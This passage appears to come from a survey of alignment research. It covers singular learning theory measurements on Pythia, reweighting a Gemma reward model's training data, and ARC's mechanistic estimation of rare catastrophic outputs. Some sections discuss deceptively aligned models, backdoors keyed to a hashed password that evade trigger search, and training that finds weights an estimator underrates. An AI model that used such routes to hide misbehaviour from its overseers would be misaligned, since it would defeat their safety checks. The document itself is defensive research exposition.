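Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the geometry of the loss agrees with what the parts of a network do. They used Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model with 154 saved checkpoints, and the task of choosing the right closing bracket. They first identified a circuit of 26 components without using SLT, by switching parts of the network off. When they removed the signal that tracks open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random signals of the same size left accuracy at around 60%.

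They then measured the geometry of all 144 components in the model. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of switching each one off, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). When they replaced the artificial bracket strings with brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

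The results were weaker for changes over time, which matter for monitoring a training run. Ji and colleagues tracked each component's total curvature, a standard measure of how strongly small changes to the weights affect predictions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect on the output. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they used the typical effect across the whole model instead of the component's own. Most of the signal was a trend shared by the entire network, which does little to help a developer identify which part is changing.

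A second measure counts the directions in which the loss rises steeply, which is closer to what the LLC is supposed to capture. This count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 with changes in those inside it. The circuit's components grew in importance along directions that were already steep, so the count did not reflect the growth. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn developers that a mechanism is getting stronger.

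The best measure was a simpler one, for which Ji and colleagues scaled each component's output up or down slightly and recorded how much the predictions changed. The size of this change correlated at 0.97 with the effect of switching the component off. That is not very surprising, since turning an output down a little is a mild version of switching it off. But once they accounted for this measure, total curvature had almost no remaining connection with the effect of switching a component off.

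Ji and colleagues also calculated how much SLT's estimate adds to ordinary curvature. As long as the weights stayed close enough to the trained ones to preserve the model's predictions, the first correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate at the setting they checked. Such corrections were more informative for pairs of components. Their correlation with the extra effect of switching off two components together was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for pairs outside it. The evidence was stronger for a random walk that strayed well beyond this region. Its measurements had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's growing ability to track the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measures followed. The study covered only one model and one artificial task, so other circuits may behave differently.

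### Retraining a nine-billion-parameter model

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during RLHF. Reward models tend to prefer long answers with lists and headings, even when those answers are wrong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They changed how much each of the reward model's 74,508 training examples counted during training. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

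Wang and colleagues defined the bias using RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard. They set a target that would raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. They then estimated how each training example affected these three losses, solved the patterning equation for the examples' weights, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those examples they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas.

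The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs. The targets contain either three or fifteen losses, none of them from RewardBench 2, which is a separate benchmark.

| Test | Original model | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
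| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0. The model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Its accuracy fell slightly on the Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue. The gap disappeared for chat questions, but the scores for code hardly changed.

The theory predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. Wang and colleagues chose the target and its strength by trying several combinations on RM-Bench, which they also used to measure success. They looked at RewardBench 2 while choosing too, so neither benchmark is an independent test. The changes they asked for were about as large as the losses themselves, while the equation holds only for much smaller changes. They acknowledge that the method's success at this strength is an empirical finding and does not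 follow from the theory.

Patterning did far better than weighting examples by answer length alone. Length weighting overcorrected, making the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, raised Hard accuracy by 13.2 points in its best reported case, against 14.2 for patterning, though the two methods were used on different reward models. SteerRM needs no training, whereas patterning took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia's B200 chips, plus a full retraining for each target.

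Better data led to much higher scores than either. Wang and colleagues reproduce scores for a model of similar size, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 26 million carefully selected examples. That model reached 86.5% on Hard. They suggest that developers could combine patterning with such data collection. They do not compare patterning with weights from classical influence functions, which is the test that would best show whether SLT itself contributed to the result.

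The weights did help explain a failure. With the three-loss target, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy comparisons in which a prompt sounds dangerous but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples with a long preferred answer and a short rejected refusal, and found 2,112 of them with an average weight of only 0.27. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss of accuracy shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. The result confirmed most of their hypothesis, and this kind of tracing from a fault to the data behind it is what the program was meant to make possible.

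Without new measurements, the same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. If this pattern holds for larger models, developers could calculate the weights on a small model and apply them to a much bigger one from the same family.

Anyone can download the weights of Pythia, Gemma and Llama. When Resolution launched in 2026, its founders said Timaeus's work was reaching practical applications "at billion-parameter scale" but had yet to affect deep learning at the frontier. In its 2024 review, Timaeus named a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, as its partner for applied work. Their two joint projects were on whether SLT could distinguish memorised answers from real ability in AI evaluations, and on how far a model's weights can be compressed, which matters because a smaller file is easier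 to steal.

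## Heuristic explanations: predicting behaviour without sampling it

LLC estimates come from sampling, so they rely on the assumption that the points the random walk did not visit resemble those it did. ARC wants to avoid this assumption by deducing from a network's weights how the network behaves on average over all its inputs, including how often it would do something catastrophic.

An exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, and ARC expects a formal proof to be impossible too, so it has turned to a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they cannot find a proof.

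### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how common they are. The chance that a number near x is prime is about 1 in ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 13.8 near one million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one in 13.8², or one in 191, numbers near one million.

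Someone who knows of no connection between two events multiplies their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur, and revises the estimate if a connection turns up. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

Twin primes have several such connections. Every prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A third of all numbers are multiples of 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. The same argument for 5 gives a factor of 15/16. Together, all the known corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, raising it from one in 191 to one in 145.

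A new argument can also overturn an estimate. For the pairs x and x + 1, the first step again gives one in 191 and implies that there are infinitely many prime pairs like this. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in these arguments don't include the chance that somebody has overlooked a connection. This omission is serious when estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

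They want to turn this reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties of a good estimator. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the answer. They know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates of some kind of quantity were predictably 10% too low, it should already have raised them.

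Even a good estimator could become less accurate after being given a valid argument. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from it. Someone could therefore mislead the estimator by choosing which valid arguments to give it, and ARC lists this cherry-picking among its unsolved problems.

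For a neural network, the arguments would describe the network's structure in a formal language. ARC does not expect people to read them, since only the estimator has to use them. An explanation could therefore be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. This differs greatly from mechanistic interpretability, which mostly looks for explanations that a person can follow.

### Why there should be an explanation at all

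ARC's approach relies on the no-coincidence principle, the principle that whenever a simple heuristic argument makes a fact look extremely improbable, some structure explains it. The idea comes from a similar claim by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about coincidences in mathematics.

The principle does not imply that everything has an explanation. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) gives the example that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones. There may be no explanation short of calculating the digits, but none is needed, because random digits would do the same about half the time. Luck would not be a plausible explanation, however, if an apparently random reversible circuit left every string of bits unchanged. Such a circuit shuffles the possible strings. With ten bits there are 1,024 strings, and the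 number of ways to shuffle them has more than 2,600 digits.

A trained network is more like the circuit than like π, because random weights would almost never achieve its low loss. The principle therefore implies that its weights contain structure that explains the loss. The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematics. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random selection from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without formal rules they cannot tell how often they would accept a bad argument.

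ARC also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its proposal, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who accepts it, then adds the two. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would do this with probability 2^-1000, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that lists all the answers removes that surprise but takes 1,000 bits to state, so the total stays the same. A 60-bit rule that implies every answer reduces the total to 60. ARC describes the framework as informal, with many details still missing.

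### Why structure should beat sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the practical benefit with an example. Suppose a program reads a model's output and marks it as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an explanation of the model and the program shows that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. With the explanation, it takes about a million for each condition, or 3 million in total.

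The calculation in this example assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause triggered all three at once, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, yet measurements of the separate conditions would look exactly the same. A deceptive model that had found its opportunity could well be such a cause. The explanation therefore has to capture any such connection between the conditions, and ARC's whole program is an attempt to ensure that it does.

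### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this hope into a conjecture in 2025. In its first version, the matching sampling principle (MSP) says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. **Running time.** G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
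2. **Squared error.** The squared difference between G's estimate and the network's true average output is at most ε² times the variance of the output over random inputs.
3. **Method.** G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

G has to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. With ε = 0.01, sampling means running the network on 10,000 random inputs and averaging the results. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, its variance is 1/4, and the typical error is 0.005.

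The order of the quantifiers requires one estimator to work for all networks with the same architecture, so any facts about a particular network have to come from π. The same π must also work at every tolerance, so it cannot be tailored to one level of accuracy.

To see why ARC believes this, take a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple heuristic argument says that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. ARC considers two possible causes:

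- Different parts of the circuit may use the same input. A circuit that outputs 1 when "a and b" and "b and c" are both true does so for 1/8 of inputs. Treating the two parts as independent gives 1/16, because it overlooks that they share b. An explanation can identify the shared input, and the estimator can then correct the figure without running the circuit.
- Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The percentage itself is luck, with no structure behind it. The explanation says which bits matter, and the estimator uses its time to check the 1,024 cases.

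The second case also shows why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. With time for only 512 checks, the estimator can check half of the combinations and count each of the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a moderate improvement. ARC hopes, although the conjecture does not guarantee it, that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

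### Stopping the explanation from stating the answer

This first version has a loophole. The true average is a single number, so π could contain it and G could read it out. That would meet the limits on time and error without explaining anything.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For a chatbot, c might be the start of a conversation and x the rest. The explanation is fixed first, then c is random, and G must estimate the average output over x for that particular c. Written out, the requirement on the error becomes

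E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

where E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to list an answer for each. The practical way to do well is to describe how the network produces its outputs.

G only has to be accurate on average over contexts. An adversary could choose a context that contains a complicated program for the network to run, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every such program.

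The revised principle is still only a claim that a good explanation exists, which is little help to a developer who cannot find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, under which every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that receives the same random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. E builds up an explanation of the structure in the weights as T creates it. The limit on the error now applies on average over training runs as well as contexts.

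E may take as long as T, up to a constant factor. If it takes exactly as long, the developer needs twice as much computation as for training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. ARC hopes for this doubling, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee it, since the formal statement would also allow E to take ten or a hundred times as long as T.

Even in this form the claim is very strong. As Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, it would mean that someone given the training histories of two chess-playing networks could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play any games, by reasoning about the rules and the strategies each has learned.

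### What "mechanistic" rules out

Without the third requirement, the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two. Yet ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and nobody can prove or refute the full conjecture without one. ARC says its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview, which ARC published in June 2026, offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as the whole. For example, if the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, someone using a mechanistic method should not infer from this that they do so in general.

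This leads to estimates that look perverse. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits, and so about one million possible inputs, and someone checks 100 of them and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate that the circuit always outputs 1. According to Gabriel Wu, a deductive method with no other information should count those 100 inputs as 1 and every other input as 50/50, which gives an average of 0.50005. If the circuit really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimate should change only when the estimator receives that explanation.

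For ordinary software this would be a bad way to use evidence. But it makes sense for a model that might be deceptively aligned.

Mechanistic methods can still use randomness to choose which cases to examine closely, as long as they do not treat those cases as representative. Picking test inputs by a fixed formula and generalising from them still counts as sampling, even though it involves no randomness.

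### Propagating estimates through a small network

ARC's best-developed mechanistic method works through a network layer by layer. It summarises the distribution of values at one layer, then uses that summary to calculate one for the next. More detailed summaries give better estimates.

Take a network with one input x, which follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The network uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. It has two hidden layers:

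- The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x).
- The second layer computes u = h₁ − h₂ and v = h₁ + h₂, and outputs ReLU(u) and ReLU(v).

This network is simple enough to solve directly. For every input, u equals x and v equals the absolute value of x, so the true averages of the two outputs are 0.399 and 0.798. The methods below do not use this shortcut.

**Mean propagation** records the mean of each neuron and the average variance of the layer, and treats the neurons as independent. Both h₁ and h₂ have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If they were independent, u would have mean 0 and variance 0.682. The method then treats u as Gaussian. The ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 has an average of 0.399 times the Gaussian's standard deviation, so the method estimates 0.329, which is too low.

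**Covariance propagation** also records how each pair of neurons varies together. Whenever one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, the other is 0, so their product is always 0. Their covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including it raises the variance of u to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is correct. As with the twin primes, the method first assumes independence and then corrects for a dependence.

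For v, covariance propagation gives 0.824, which is still too high. The real v is never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative about 9% of the time, and ReLU would raise those values to 0.

**Cumulant propagation** adds further terms to the summary. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure, among other things, how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are 0 for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from a Gaussian. The third cumulant of v is 0.218. The correction is a sixth of this number times −0.605, a coefficient that depends on ReLU and on v's mean and variance. This lowers the estimate by 0.022, to 0.802.

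| Method | Average of ReLU(u) | Average of ReLU(v) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean propagation | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Cumulant propagation, third order | 0.399 | 0.802 |
| True value | 0.399 | 0.798 |

These figures use the exact covariance and third cumulant, which can be computed only because the network is so small. In larger networks the method has to approximate them. Wu and colleagues use a simplified formula for the covariance between different neurons. The formula works well in wide networks with random weights, where these covariances are usually small.

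The relation between covariance and independence is exact, since for any two quantities

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X, Y) is their second-order cumulant, or covariance. Presuming independence means setting that last term to 0. Cumulant propagation extends the idea to larger groups, by keeping the cumulants up to some order and setting the rest to 0.

A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones. Each further order multiplies the number by 256, so keeping them all is infeasible in a large network.

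In wide random networks, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can change that, because it may produce weights for which some high-order cumulant matters more than all the low-order ones. ARC suggests that an explanation would help in such cases by specifying which correlations the estimator should track. In the circuit example, the equivalent advice specified which inputs mattered.

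### From an estimate to a safer model

The June 2026 overview describes how ARC would use all this to align a powerful model:

1. Watch the model's training and detect structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe.
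4. Train the model to lower that estimate until it is acceptably small.

Training against a mechanistic estimate could remove failures too rare to appear in SGD's batches. Ordinary training cannot correct these failures, but the estimate can be above zero even if nobody has ever seen one. Wu and colleagues add that their estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them directly.

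In the last step, training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk, by finding weights whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC proposes to update the explanation throughout training, so that the advice to the estimator includes anything new the model learns. For example, if the model's harmful plan relied on a chemical reaction unknown to science, the estimate would account for that reaction too.

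This is also why ARC wants to watch training rather than study the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. If a model's weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. But an observer who had followed the training would have seen each structure as it formed.

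The methods above assume an input distribution with a precise mathematical description, but no formula describes how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The overview accepts that developers must learn this from samples. It argues that this is safe because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nothing has shaped the inputs to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. Developers would therefore sample the inputs but analyse the model mechanistically.

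ARC also needs a precise definition of the outcomes to avoid, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. The step with the least technical support is turning structure into advice. ARC currently guesses that the advice should be compressed descriptions of the network. In the overview's example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the entire network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, so a very short program describes it completely. But that program would have to repeat the whole training run, which is far too slow for an estimator. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example of this step that it fully understands, and the overview says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

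## What ARC's estimation methods have achieved

ARC first tested its estimation methods on small trained language models in 2024, and later on networks with random weights. In both cases, it compared them with random sampling. For the language models, it also used a stronger baseline that searches for inputs that trigger a rare output.

### Rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each takes a text as input and outputs the most probable next token, according to its own predictions. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token, given a precise description of the random texts it will receive.

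The texts came from eight distributions. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of Python tokens that always end with a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each token is drawn independently, so most of the texts are gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

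To find the true token probabilities, ARC ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts from each input distribution. It then picked 256 tokens whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. ARC limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of 0.

Importance sampling makes a rare output more common in the samples, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target token exactly when a text starts with a certain word, which happens once in a million texts. A researcher could start half of the samples with that word and count each hit as two millionths. Averaging over all the samples then gives the correct probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton's two versions use gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. One adjusts each position in the text separately,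 while the other can also find combinations, such as two matching tokens at the end.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find a triggering text. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence to the model's internal values:

1. Run the model on n random texts and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the texts.
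3. Treat the parts as independent, and combine the first part from every text with the second part from every text.
4. Count how many of these n² combinations would make the model output the target token.

With 65,536 texts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. QLD still starts from random samples, so it is only partly mechanistic.

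Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so the same proportional error matters as much on a one-in-a-billion token as on a more common one. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

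Averaged over the eight distributions, both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The simpler method did barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every token, which Wu and Hilton treat as the performance of plain sampling. The version that can find combinations of tokens did better on larger models, probably because those models' outputs depend more on how tokens interact.

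These scores depend on an adjustment that would be impossible in practice. Many of the methods often gave an estimate of 0, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not know any true probabilities, since the method is supposed to find them. They propose a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

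Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks might prefer QLD for that reason.

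### Why searching for triggers can fail

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though importance sampling outperformed it. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function with 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of that output as 0. But treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of one in 2^256.

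If a model had a backdoor that made it misbehave only after reading a secret password, and its weights contained only the password's hash, a search would have almost no chance of finding the password.

Another reason is that ARC plans to train models to lower such estimates. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause a rare failure and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. An estimate that doesn't need such inputs could provide a new way to make failures rarer.

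Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive alignment with a distribution wide enough that every input the model might receive in use has at least a tiny probability. The developer would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model's behavior could not qualify by accident.

Their experiment is far from this. It concerns single tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The failures that matter probably involve long texts or a series of actions in the world.

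### Wide networks with random weights

In 2026 Wu and colleagues studied a simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron passes its value to every neuron in the next layer. They gave the MLPs random weights and drew the inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Their method was also stricter, because it had to estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running the network.

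Training usually starts from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for such networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimation method each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of each layer's values forward to the next. For a network of width n, meaning n neurons per layer, and a target squared error of ε², the running times grow as follows:

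- Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it runs the network 1/ε² times and each run takes about n² operations.
- The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε².

The saving is a factor of n, so it grows with the width. Constant factors also matter, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular saving at a given width. The proof applies to fairly accurate estimates for networks with a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe the proof would extend to it with more work.

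The saving required changes to the method ARC described in 2022. A rough formula is good enough for covariances between different neurons, but a neuron's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so using the formula there leaves an error that persists at any width. Wu and colleagues calculate such terms more precisely. With this correction, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that falls as 1/n^K, where n is the network's width, so at third order, doubling the width cuts the squared error by a factor of eight. Without the correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

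They measured the saving in computation on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs to estimate the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the methods outperformed random sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings, and cumulant propagation sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on it by a factor of only 1 to 10.

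These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding some redundant ones that the code performs but better code could skip. Measured by running time, ARC's methods are often slower than sampling. ARC made no serious attempt to make them run fast on real hardware, and Wu and colleagues expect that more engineering would fix the problem.

### Events too rare for sampling to see

To test low-probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that returns 1 if a neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as it takes to run the network on 5,695 random inputs.

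If the true probability is one in 570,000, about 100 times lower than one in 5,695, sampling would miss the event completely about 99% of the time and otherwise overestimate its probability by a factor of at least 100. At this level, the typical error of cumulant propagation was under 30% of the true probability. It continued to beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were around one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

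This is ARC's best evidence that deduction from a network's weights can estimate the probability of an event too rare to observe. But the event is simple, and a random network has no hidden mechanism for a trigger to activate, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a backdoor.

In a first attempt at training on such estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary SGD with a similar number of operations per step. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random networks, and the smaller network's weights stop being random once training begins.

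Even in random networks, depth makes estimation harder. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. At third order, doubling the depth could then multiply the error by eight. In networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the estimate has to be very accurate.

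### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

In 2025 ARC developed a different method on a problem in geometry. A flat cut through the centre of a sphere divides it into two equal halves. The problem is to find what fraction of a sphere in many dimensions lies in all of k such halves chosen at random. If the halves were independent, the fraction would be 1/2^k. For two halves this gives 1/4, which is right if the cuts are perpendicular, but if the directions the halves face are 60 degrees apart, the fraction is 1/3.

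ARC's method starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and incorporates the halves one at a time. After each half, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of limited degree, and then it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. ARC reports that the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

The approach also works for random logical formulas, such as "(a or b or not c) and (b or not d or e)", where the goal is to estimate the fraction of true-or-false settings that satisfy the formula. A third application is estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. To compute a permanent, one multiplies the entries for each way of choosing one from every row and column, then adds up the products.

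The Alignment Research Center classifies such problems as expectations of random products. For the halves of a sphere, each factor is 1 if a point lies in the corresponding half and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only for points in every half.

All of these results depend on randomness. In 2025 ARC had no general solution for halfspaces drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm. The learned case is closer to a neural network, since each ReLU neuron divides its inputs into those that activate it and those that do not.

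### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, invited outsiders to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants estimate the average output of a random ReLU network from its weights, the same task that Wu and colleagues had studied. They may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

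AIcrowd gives each entry a fixed budget of arithmetic operations per network. The score is the squared error of the final layer's estimates multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower is better. The share has a minimum value, so an entry with inaccurate estimates can't win just by using very few operations. AIcrowd decides the final ranking on networks that no contestant has seen.

The warm-up round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used eight-layer networks of width 256. Its leading entries appeared to combine variants of ARC's own third-order method with small trained networks. Phase 1, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), raised the depth to 32 layers and offered $50,000 in prizes. The new compute budget was enough to run each network on roughly 65,000 inputs.

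AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods at this depth in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC's expectation could still be right, because it was about the best possible algorithm rather than the best that contestants would find in a summer. But many people were competing for the prizes, and the methods ARC believes in did not perform best.

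The successful samplers did much better than plain random sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs. By the contestant's own figures, it scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. In ARC's terms this is still sampling, although the inputs are not random.

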